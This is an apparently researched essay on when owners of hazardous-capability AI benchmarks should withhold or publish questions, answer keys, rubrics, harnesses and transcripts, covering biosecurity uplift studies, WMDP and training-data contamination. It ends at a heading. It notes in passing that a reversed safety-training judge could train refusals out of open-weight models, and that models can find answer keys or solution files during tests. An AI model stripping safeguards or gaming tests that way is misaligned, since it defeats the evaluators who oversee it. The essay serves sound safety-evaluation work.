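# Withholding and Sharing AI Benchmarks That Measure Hazardous Capabilities

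## Hazardous-capability benchmarks and the parts they are made of

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a method for scoring a model's responses. Because every model faces the same set, people can compare the scores. Most benchmarks cover ordinary skills such as mathematics or programming. Hazardous-capability benchmarks cover skills that bear on serious harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry and computer security. For example, one might test whether a model can work out why a virus culture failed, or whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a program. Almost all of these are dual-use benchmarks, meaning that they test capabilities that serve both legitimate work and serious harm. A vaccine researcher and someone trying to make a weapon run into many of the same laboratory problems, so a model that can solve those problems can help either of them.

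### Who runs the tests and what depends on the scores

AI companies write some of these tests themselves and get others from outside. SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, supplies several of the best-known biology tests and also runs them as an independent evaluator. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates the pace of this testing. OpenAI gave the testers access to the model on October 26, 2026, received their preliminary findings four days later and their final report on November 13, and released the model on November 17.

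Governments test models too. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft guidance that draws on the center's work with American developers to evaluate leading models. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a similar guide for outside evaluators. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

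The scores matter because companies tie their safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the new model's abilities and risks, sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use such weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the upper one, CB-2, if it can stand in for the specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to new kinds of weapon. To help judge whether a model has reached a threshold, Anthropic sets a reference score for each test. On a multiple-choice virology test, for instance, it considers a result notable if the model at least matches the human experts' average of 0.221, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58.

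A score like that is not conclusive by itself. Anthropic also had experts test the model by hand, found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed CB-1, and applied the CB-1 protections anyway. These include automatic filters on conversations, controls on who may have the filters lifted, and security against theft of the model. A few weeks later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one underlying model in two forms: Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is for everyone, and Mythos, which is for organisations that apply for access.

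OpenAI uses thresholds named "High" and "Critical". Under its definition, one way for a model to reach Critical cyber capability is to find and build working attacks on many well-defended real systems without human help. In 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a new model. Customers, governments and rival companies have an interest in whether such a conclusion is right, but few of them can run the tests.

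### What a model can do and what it will answer

A capability test measures how well a model performs a task when it attempts it. A refusal test, such as SecureBio's BioTIER, measures how often a model declines hazardous requests, and usually also whether it still helps with harmless ones. The two are easy to confuse because a model that refuses a question and a model that cannot answer it both fail to produce the answer.

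*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three biology tasks. Three models refused every attempt at the most sensitive task, which involves getting DNA orders past the checks that manufacturers run. These models were among the strongest available, but they would have scored zero if the researchers had counted refusals as failures. The researchers instead left out refused samples. SecureBio does the same and labels the result "refusal-corrected".

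The corrected score covers only the samples that a model attempts. On another of the tasks, designing DNA fragments, Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score but refused more than half of the samples. Liu and colleagues rightly flag such scores as low-confidence, since the samples that a model attempts may differ from those it refuses. Developers can also get around the problem by testing a version of the model without its safeguards, which outsiders can do only if the developer lets them. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, and even that version occasionally refused.

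One set of tasks can measure both capability and refusal. SecureBio ran a test of screening evasion on several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra. To measure capability, it tested a variant without biological safeguards, which scored 69.8%. The test also measured refusal in an early variant with only the external filters switched off. That variant refused 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused the task throughout, so the public would probably not have noticed the problem, but those refusals had come almost entirely from the external filters.

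### From multiple choice to agents

The virology test in Anthropic's system card is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety. It has 279 questions on laboratory methods and failed experiments, 172 of which require the model to read an image. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. It is still hard; expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to an Epoch AI review of the biology tests that AI companies use. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%.

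Unlike a multiple-choice test, an agentic test gives the model tools and a job to finish. In the most innocuous task in ABC-Bench, the model must write a script that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA by a standard method. The model receives written instructions, a command line, a programming environment, web search and a simulator of the robot, and can take as many steps as it needs before submitting the script. Software then checks whether the script loads the right equipment, calculates the right volumes, moves the right liquids and incubates the mixture properly, giving partial credit for each criterion met. Nine human experts averaged 0.20, and two of the eight models scored 1.00 in all ten runs. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* cautions that the whole benchmark covers only a "narrow slice" of what an attacker would need.

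Real test items in this field are awkward to discuss openly, so the example here is invented and harmless. Suppose that a university group writes 300 items on laboratory troubleshooting. In one, a gel shows no band although the control sample worked; in another, yeast will not grow on fresh plates. The group marks multiple-choice items with an answer key and short written diagnoses with rubrics. It shares 200 items with developers and other researchers. The other 100 form a held-out set, meaning benchmark items that the owner keeps from developers and the public in order to check scores on the shared items. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists a real test on the same general subject, TroubleshootingBench, among its safety evaluations. If the invented test were about a dangerous virus instead of yeast, its structure would be the same, but the case for sharing it would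 change.

### The artifacts behind a score

The owner of a benchmark can publish or withhold each of its parts separately. An artifact here is any one of these parts: the questions, the answer key, the rubrics, the harness, the transcripts, the human baselines or the detailed results.

The questions or tasks determine what a score measures. If the answers to half of the 300 troubleshooting items were in a supplier's manual, a score of 60% would reflect knowledge of manuals more than skill at diagnosis, and only a biologist who had read the items would notice. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to inspect test items by hand where they can. In an agentic test, the wording of the instructions matters as much as their subject. Liu and colleagues worded the prompt for the screening task to conceal the task's purpose, and they left the prompt out when they published their work.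 The omission is sensible, but it means that readers cannot judge how much the wording affected which models refused.

The answer key contains the reference answers used to grade a model's answers, so errors in the key can make the score wrong. In a benchmark of 300 multiple-choice questions, 15 wrong entries in the key would give a model that answered every question correctly a score of 95%. Specialists in the field need both the key and the questions to find such errors, because they can't check a list of letters without knowing what was asked.

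Open-ended answers need a rubric, the written criteria for awarding marks. Anthropic printed a general one for its expert reviewers, which runs from 0, for nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Publishing that rubric reveals nothing about the answers, but a rubric for a single item has to list what a correct answer contains, so it comes close to being the answer. Item rubrics are also hard to write. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), who had a language model mark written laboratory instructions in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, name the sequence of steps and clarity among the unsolved difficulties. Anthropic says the automatic marking of its DNA screening test may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not work. Anyone who wants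 to mark the answers again, or check whether the first marking was fair, needs the criteria.

The harness is the code and environment that run a model on the tasks and record its answers. It determines how the question is presented to the model, which tools the model has, how long it may reason and how many attempts it gets. These choices affect scores. When Anthropic updated its implementation of VCT, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful for its risk assessment, and they hardly matter there because both models score far above the experts, but they would matter for a ranking. Liu and colleagues found a larger effect when they tried the robot task on a real robot. A human assistant passed error messages back to the model until its script ran, and all three attempts assembled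 the DNA, a better rate than in simulation, where the model did not always check its own work. An engineer who wants to reproduce a score needs the harness and its settings as well as the questions.

Transcripts record the input, the model's output and any use of tools in each run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping them in full, along with the logs of any model used for marking. Many faults are invisible without transcripts. A model may have found the benchmark's answers online or a solution file left in the test environment, or it may have declined part of the task without saying so. In some of SecureBio's runs, GPT-6.2 Astra replaced a high-risk DNA sequence with a harmless one and then continued helping, which a count of refusals would miss. An auditor would ask for the transcripts early on, but a transcript normally reproduces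 the question and, where the model did well, contains a good answer.

A score of 61% on VCT means little unless the reader knows how virologists score on it. The experts in ABC-Bench had at most five hours per task, earned $200 for each one they finished and could not use AI. They also had to write code for jobs that many biologists would do with a dedicated design tool, and Liu and colleagues concede that this may have held them back. Published figures for the VCT baseline differ slightly. Anthropic and Epoch AI give 22.1%, while SecureBio's recent chart shows 21.6%. The gap is trivial beside current scores, but Anthropic also uses the baseline as its threshold for a notable result. To weigh a claim that a model "beats experts", a reader needs to know who the experts were, what tools and time they had, and which items they answered.

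Results are the last part of a benchmark, and the part owners publish most freely. SecureBio's public dashboard shows scores for models from nine companies over more than three years, without revealing any test items. Item-by-item results show differences that totals hide. For example, two models might each solve 180 of the 300 troubleshooting items, one failing only the hardest and the other failing items of every difficulty. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each item's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The paper reports two findings that average scores could not have shown: many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks no longer distinguish between models, and recent gains are mostly on the difficult tasks.

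Owners have two reasons to keep some of this material back. One is information hazard, the risk of harm from spreading true information. For example, a question about a failed virus culture, together with its correct answer, is practical advice. The other is contamination, the exposure of a model to test material, in training or during the test, which makes its score misleading. A test about dangerous pathogens carries both risks, while the invented yeast test carries only the second, because people can do little damage with yeast. An outsider checking a score on a pathogen test will ask for the questions, the key, the item rubrics and the transcripts. An attacker could learn from these same files, or the next model could get the answers from them.

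## When a benchmark is itself an information hazard

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard broadly enough to include true information that has not spread but might, and information that does no harm itself but enables someone to do it. The definition excludes false information, so a wrong entry in an answer key is only a fault in the test. Bostrom also sorted these hazards by the form the information takes. A data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea whose details a capable person can work out alone; sometimes learning that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points to facts that are already public. Any hint about which methods experts fear helps an attacker who would otherwise have to search through countless ways to do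 harm.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) found no clear line in biology between safe and dangerous findings, and instead offered rules of thumb for telling serious hazards from slight ones. The hazard of a piece of information depends on how much harm it makes possible beyond what people could do with information they can already find. When a harmful project needs several pieces, the one that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous, and any single piece matters less while many others are missing. The hazard also depends on who is likely to misuse the information. Publishing an easy result changes little for a state weapons programme that can rediscover it, but may help amateurs, most of whom would never have found it themselves.

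### What each part of a benchmark gives away

A benchmark question can be hazardous even without its answer. If a virologist asks why a method failed at a particular step, the reader learns that the method is worth trying and which step is likely to cause trouble. Multiple-choice questions reveal more than open-ended ones because they list the right answer among a few options, and a reader who cannot identify it can ask a model to.

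An answer key gives readers the correct answers, and an item rubric gives away nearly as much. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the AI company Reflection, describes one way to limit this risk. Reflection had 20 people with no scientific education use one of two models to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, and worked with the firm Nemesys Insights on the marking criteria. The rubric covers 14 elements of a sound plan. Its writers deliberately left out several other key elements so that the rubric would not itself become a hazard. The drawback is that a plan lacking one of those elements loses no marks for it.

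The harness looks like the safest part, since most of it is routine code. The exception is a harness that marks answers automatically, because its marking program can also be used for reinforcement learning. In this common training method, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For the DNA-fragment task in ABC-Bench, software checks the length and number of the fragments, their overlaps, and whether they rebuild the target sequence exactly, so no biologist has to mark the answers. Unlike an answer key, which can mark only its own questions, general checks like these also work on new tasks.

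The methods used to score a model can be very similar to those used to train it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the judge that rewarded the model during safety training resembles the one in Reflection's safety evaluation, in that both give credit for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Someone who reversed that rule could use it to train the refusals away. This risk is inferred from how training works, not from a recorded case. It also requires computing power, engineering skill and a model with downloadable weights, so it comes more from organised groups than from lone amateurs.

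Detailed results are hazardous when they help someone choose a tool. The *Beam Model Technical Report* ranks 13 models with downloadable weights on getting DNA orders past screening, and separately gives the share of high-risk biology requests that each one refused. Ten of them refused 35.9% or fewer. A reader can compare the two charts to find which capable model refuses least. Regulators and developers can make the same comparison, which is a good reason to publish the charts.

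A result can also prove that an attack works. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, a guide for researchers, warns that demonstrating a threat in practice may compound the information hazard, and recommends taking as few steps as possible towards a real threat. Simulation scores fall well short of a practical demonstration, but the transcript of a successful run can be as sensitive as the answer key.

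### The argument for withholding

An owner who keeps part of a benchmark private on these grounds relies on five premises:

1. The part contains hazardous information.
2. Attackers cannot get that information as easily elsewhere.
3. Information is what would-be attackers lack.
4. Withholding the part keeps the information from them.
5. The loss to science is smaller than the harm avoided, or the owner can make it good another way.

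The owner has to check these premises for each part of a benchmark, because they can all be true of the answer key but not of the harness. If any premise is false for a part, the argument fails for that part, although the owner may still want to withhold it to prevent contamination.

Whether part of a benchmark contains hazardous information depends on the items. The invented yeast test contains none. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, another SecureBio benchmark, covers practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons, so its answer key is much more likely to contain hazardous information. Most dual-use benchmarks probably mix harmless items with a few that worry specialists, which is a reason to sort the items rather than withhold the whole benchmark.

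The better a question is as a test, the more its answer adds to what attackers can already find in public. This is because test writers avoid questions that anyone could answer with a quick search, which would measure little. VCT was designed to avoid them, and a study described below suggests that it succeeded, since novices with the internet but no AI scored 5.1%.

Downloadable models are now a better comparison than search engines. On the text-only part of VCT, the best of the 13 downloadable models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* scored 56.4%, so an attacker can get right answers to more than half of those questions without the answer key. The key would still show a novice which of the model's answers are right, which a novice canneasily tell alone. It adds most on the questions that no model can answer, and by the reasoning of Lewis and colleagues, these hardest pieces most need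 protection. The more reliably freely available models can answer a question, the weaker the case for keeping its answer private.

### Do would-be attackers lack information?

Two studies from February 2026 support different conclusions about this premise. Both compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus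 from its genetic sequence. The virus used was a harmless one of a kind common in gene therapy. Each task came with a goal but no protocol, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). On growing cells alone, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single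 model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which suggests that models may have helped people make progress even if they didn't finish. The trial makes a very large effect of mid-2025 models unlikely, but its results are consistent with a moderate one.

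*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people only on work done on a computer. Scale AI, the data company that ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, says this was for safety, because participants would still have to turn whatever they learned into action. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one coding task each, either with or without models. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and the longest allowed 13 hours.

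Here the models made a large difference, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts outscored novices with models only on the test of general molecular biology. Nearly nine in ten participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. But the written part of the study had only ten participants, and everyone knew which condition they were in.

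Models made no real difference on one long virology task in this study, an exception to the average result. Novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. All of them had received the published paper that describes the method, so this is the result we would expect if models help mainly by supplying information. The evidence is weak, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help.

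The two studies are compatible. The computer tasks mostly required information, which the models supplied. The laboratory tasks also required manual skill and the ability to notice when something had gone wrong, and few people completed them with or without a model. A real attacker would face the same difficulties as people in the laboratory, plus obstacles that Hong and colleagues left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up the room. Novices can fail even at planning on paper. In Reflection's trial, which used models from 2026, 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, but the trial had no comparison group without AI, so it cannot show how much the models helped.

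For novices, the premise is at best half true. None of these studies gave anyone an answer key, and a key should help a novice less than a model does, because a key covers only a few hundred fixed questions and a model answers whatever question comes up. A trained biologist, however, already has the manual skill and may lack one particular fact. Lewis and colleagues add that information is especially hazardous where it can substitute for another resource an attacker lacks. Items that let people skip equipment, money or practice are therefore a concern, and the relative importance of information and these other resources may change as laboratory work becomes cheaper and more automated.

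### What secrecy achieves and what it costs

Withholding works best against people who could not produce the information themselves. A skilled group can write its own questions and work out the answers. Secrecy also works badly when it comes late. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public quarrel over whether to release something draws attention to it and shows bad actors which approaches experts consider dangerous. Bostrom similarly points out that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. Benchmark owners therefore do better to decide whether to withhold material before they circulate any of it. If they are unsure, they have a reason to start by withholding, because they can publish a file later but can't take it back.

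Secrecy can also hide that a danger is smaller than people think. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they got permission to publish without its genetic sequence. According to Lewis and colleagues, withholding the sequence severely restricted how many groups could work on a remedy. When other laboratories received the bacterial strains, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins. A benchmark with a private answer key has the same problem, because outsiders can't tell whether an alarming score reflects a dangerous model or a faulty key.

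Some of what owners withhold carries no hazard. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight AI companies for the research institute Epoch AI and concluded that information hazards probably did not fully explain the missing detail. For one trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores. The rubric might have helped an attacker, but it is hard to see how the range could have, and readers needed the range to make sense of the threshold Anthropic had set.

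### WMDP, a benchmark written for release

Another way to limit the loss is to publish a safer substitute. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The version of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) in the paper has 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on computer security and 412 on chemistry. Li and colleagues objected that existing tests of hazardous capabilities were private and narrow, which held back research on reducing the risk. Above all, they wanted a public test for unlearning, the removal of selected knowledge from a trained model.

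They solved this by asking about knowledge close to the hazardous kind. Their questions fall between general knowledge, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware, and directly dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for producing a weapon. Some questions concern a precursor, something a person would need to know first. Others concern a neighbour, a less sensitive matter within the same topic, or a component, one part of a harmful whole. If the secret were a bakery's recipe, a precursor question might ask how to keep a sourdough starter alive, a neighbour question might ask about a similar loaf from another bakery, and a component question might ask about the glaze.

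Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from threat models, which are accounts of the stages an attack would go through. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality, and the whole set cost more than $200,000. To screen for hazards, domain experts also flagged questions they considered sensitive, and Li and colleagues dropped those at once. Because most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, two more experts then examined every question in those fields. Outside lawyers helped assess whether the set complied with American export controls. The list of topics omits some areas of biology because even naming them in public seemed unwise.

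The screening removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept as a private set to test whether the public biology questions were good proxies. They ran two models on both sets, before and after unlearning, and found similar accuracy on the two sets each time. The public questions therefore seem to track the sensitive ones. The check covered only one field and two models, both modest by today's standards. It also compared one set of multiple-choice questions with another, so it does not show that either set predicts practical help with a weapon.

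The release did make the unlearning research possible. The method that Li and colleagues introduced lowered a small model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, while the score of the model, Zephyr-7B, on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, its score on ordinary virology also fell, from 52.4% to 22.9%, and in a separate experiment on computer security, further training restored the lost knowledge. Researchers still use the benchmark to study unlearning. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, compares a newer unlearning method with earlier ones. Such work requires a test that any group can run repeatedly without asking permission.

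WMDP's weakness is its lack of realism. According to Li and colleagues, a low score is informative because a model that lacks the knowledge probably cannot help with misuse. A high score is less informative, since the model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps. Many of the biology questions also come from open-access papers that models had probably seen in training, so a model may score well from memory alone. Ho and Berg thought the questions often resembled a science quiz and considered VCT substantially more informative about real risk. This is partly because WMDP's designers focused more on unlearning than on laboratory skill. But the benchmark also excludes the most sensitive practical detail for safety reasons, so it can hardly measure whether a model has that detail.

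The biology questions have also become too easy. In the original paper, GPT-4 scored 81.6% on biology, 59.7% on chemistry and 51.8% on computer security. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four open models on a smaller version with 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions, where they scored between 78.1% and 86.4% on biology and between 64.6% and 76.5% on chemistry. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, but the biology scores have barely changed. WMDP remains useful for unlearning research, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a new model is.

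### Hard cases

A benchmark may be hazardous even if every fact in it is already in some paper or textbook, because an expert has picked out the facts that matter from the thousands that don't and perhaps put them in order. This is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to their own paper, which draws attention to how far models lower the barriers for novices. They published aggregate results and left out operational detail. Reviewers who judge questions one at a time, as WMDP's extra reviewers did, can miss a hazard that lies in the selection, so someone has to read the whole set and ask what a reader could assemble from it. If the selection is the problem, the owner may be able to publish a small, shuffled sample of the items.

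For a dangerous procedure, a rubric that lists common mistakes may be more useful to a novice than the correct protocol. In the yeast test, such a rubric might deduct a mark from an answer that blames the incubator when the plates lack a nutrient the strain needs. Participants in the laboratory trial could easily get instructions from a model, but Hong and colleagues suspect that novices lack the background to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer. On the computer tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that the gains may come more from help with correcting major errors than from explanations. A list of expert-verified errors would give that help to anyone with a mediocre model. Owners should therefore treat such an item rubric like the answer key, even if it never gives the right answer. They can still publish the general marking scale.

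The last case is a computer-security task whose solution is already public, such as one based on an old software flaw that several people have explained online. Information matters more in this field than in biology because an attacker needs no laboratory. Lewis and colleagues note that a single person could exploit a flaw in a banking program. But the solution to this kind of task is already out, and it is of little use to an attacker once users have installed the fix. Li and colleagues did not put the security questions in WMDP through the extra review, and found that experts worried less about them than about the biology and chemistry questions. Publishing the question and written solution to such a task will usually add little risk.

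Publishing the harness needs a separate decision. Li and colleagues point out that writing an attack on a valuable target takes great skill, but that people with far less skill can use it once someone has packaged it in a standard tool. A harness that contains a ready-to-run attack may do some of that packaging. If it also automatically confirms that an attack has succeeded, people can use it to train a model on other flaws too. The task's owner could publish the description and solution but hold back the working attack and the marking program until few vulnerable systems remain. Even then, the marking program may need to stay private if it works on flaws that nobody has fixed.

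## Training-data contamination as a separate reason to withhold

Contamination makes a score wrong, which is a separate problem from an information hazard that puts people at risk. The owner of a benchmark has to keep test material from attackers to contain a hazard, but preventing contamination requires keeping it from the people who train or tune models, and from the model while it takes the test.

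Preventing contamination and preventing misuse require different remedies because the first means keeping a benchmark away from people who train models and the second means keeping it from attackers. An AI company's biosecurity staff can safely be shown a hazardous question, but they work alongside the people who train the company's next model. Encrypting a file and publishing the password beside it keeps the contents from crawlers that gather training text but doesn't stop an attacker. Secrecy to prevent contamination can also end on a fixed date, once everyone has stopped using the test, but a dangerous protocol will still be dangerous then.

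Some benchmarks look hazardous but pose only a contamination risk. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Nasri, Gurev and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents retrieve records from NCBI Virus, a public American database of viral sequences. One of its 120 queries is for the number of Lassa virus sequences collected in Africa between 2020 and 2025, which anyone can look up on the database's website. The researchers published their code but withheld the full set of queries to keep the answers out of training data. Anyone can request the full set from them.

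The parts of a benchmark also rank differently by contamination risk than by hazard. An answer key alone is a list of letters that teaches a model almost nothing, but with the questions it is ideal training data. Item rubrics and transcripts are nearly as bad because they contain answers. Total scores and human averages pose no contamination risk, and neither does the harness unless it contains solutions.

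### How test material reaches a model

The most familiar route is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text gathered largely from the web. If someone posts the yeast test on a public site, the next crawl may pick it up. Developers try to filter it out, usually by looking for documents that share runs of words with a known test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that rewording defeats that filter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that decontamination "is not an exact science". The model scored 99.79% on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, and Anthropic worries that contamination inflated the score.

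The effect of a leak depends on how often the test appears in the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models from scratch, mixing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a 5,000-problem mathematics test into the training text. Up to ten copies barely changed the scores, but about 100 copies raised them sharply. The models had only memorised the text, so when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to roughly zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test. Long solutions were also harder for the models to reproduce than short ones, which suggests that a multiple-choice key is easier to memorise than a written protocol.

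Further training on fresh text weakened the effect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) likewise reports that, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, contamination matters more with repetition and can be forgotten later in training. But the largest model Schaeffer and colleagues trained had only 344 million parameters, far fewer than any leading commercial model. In their experiments, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so ten copies may not be harmless for leading models.

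Fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on selected examples, can leave a more persistent effect. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) made 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four options and an arbitrarily assigned correct answer that nobody could work out. Singh then fine-tuned two versions of each model, gave each version the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared the two on the same tasks, so the results could not be explained by the leaked tasks being easier. Across two models and two programming languages, exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the level of guessing. Nearly all of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks, and gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points remained when Singh also changed their structure.

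Rewording probably had different effects in the two experiments because the models learned different things. The models in the mathematics experiment memorised passages, which are little use once the wording changes. Singh's models learned which value goes with which label, which they can use however someone phrases the question. Many items in a biology test also depend on a single fact, so rewording them may not remove the advantage a model gains from a leak.

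The gains in Singh's experiment were modest considering that each answer appeared 64 times in the training examples. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, reports a similar result. Deliberately training one of the models on test data helped less than the developers might have expected, and they think the rest of the training data limited the benefit.

A developer can also tune a model towards a known test without using any of its items. The team might write thousands of practice questions in the same style, or keep whichever version of the model scores best. A company that knows the yeast test is mostly about gels and plates could drill its model on those topics. If the model learns real troubleshooting, the higher score is accurate and any alarm it causes is justified, but if it learns only what the answers to such questions tend to be, the score is inflated.

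Models with web access can find the answers during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search the web over many steps on six public medical benchmarks. Their main agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions that many websites have copied. It came across the answers to only three of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and harder test. They estimate that this inflated scores by up to 4%. The largest effect was on the Humanity's Last Exam questions, where 4% is only about six questions, so the estimate is rough.

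Angulo and colleagues argue that prior access to an answer counts as contamination only when the model reaches its score by a route other than the ability being tested. Finding a laboratory method in a published paper therefore doesn't count, because doing so would help a real attacker, but finding the benchmark's own answer key does, because an attacker's problem has no answer key.

The last route is the provider's log of prompts, since anyone who tests a commercial model has to send it the questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested commercial models on newly written problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They assumed that providers do not normally train on such data, but kept back a few extra problems in case they were wrong. Policies vary by product and setting. Anthropic, for example, trains on data from users who have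 opted in. The log does not contain the answer key, but a provider could get answers from an expert or a stronger model. Questions about pathogens are also likely to set off a provider's misuse filters, and staff who use flagged prompts to improve refusals could train on the test without knowing it.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how contamination affected one of the most widely used programming benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report of the problem and the code from before programmers fixed it, and hidden tests check the model's repair. The projects, including the original fixes, are public, and many AI developers train models on them.

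To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2 Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each task's description, original fix and tests, and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A judge model graded how much new, task-specific detail the other model produced. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much.

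All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini produced a corrected rule for checking usernames when given only a task's ID number, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Such recall does not always prove that a model saw the text in training, since *Train Once, Answer All* reports that models may complete passages verbatim that they never saw in that form. But line numbers and programmers' comments are hard to guess. The size of the effect remains uncertain because OpenAI gave examples instead of estimating how many points contamination had added.

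The benchmark also had flawed tasks, which made the first problem worse. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests required details missing from the task description, such as a specific function name. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply those details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning cited from memory the software release that had introduced the unmentioned parameter. A biology rubric that requires an unstated detail would reward memorization in the same way.

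OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and urged other developers to do the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* noted a possible strategic motive, since contamination can inflate the scores of rival models, especially open ones. The caution is fair, but OpenAI also found evidence of contamination in its own model. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, because its probing had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. It later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken, so a test can be bad even if it has little contamination.

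### Public tests and fresh equivalents

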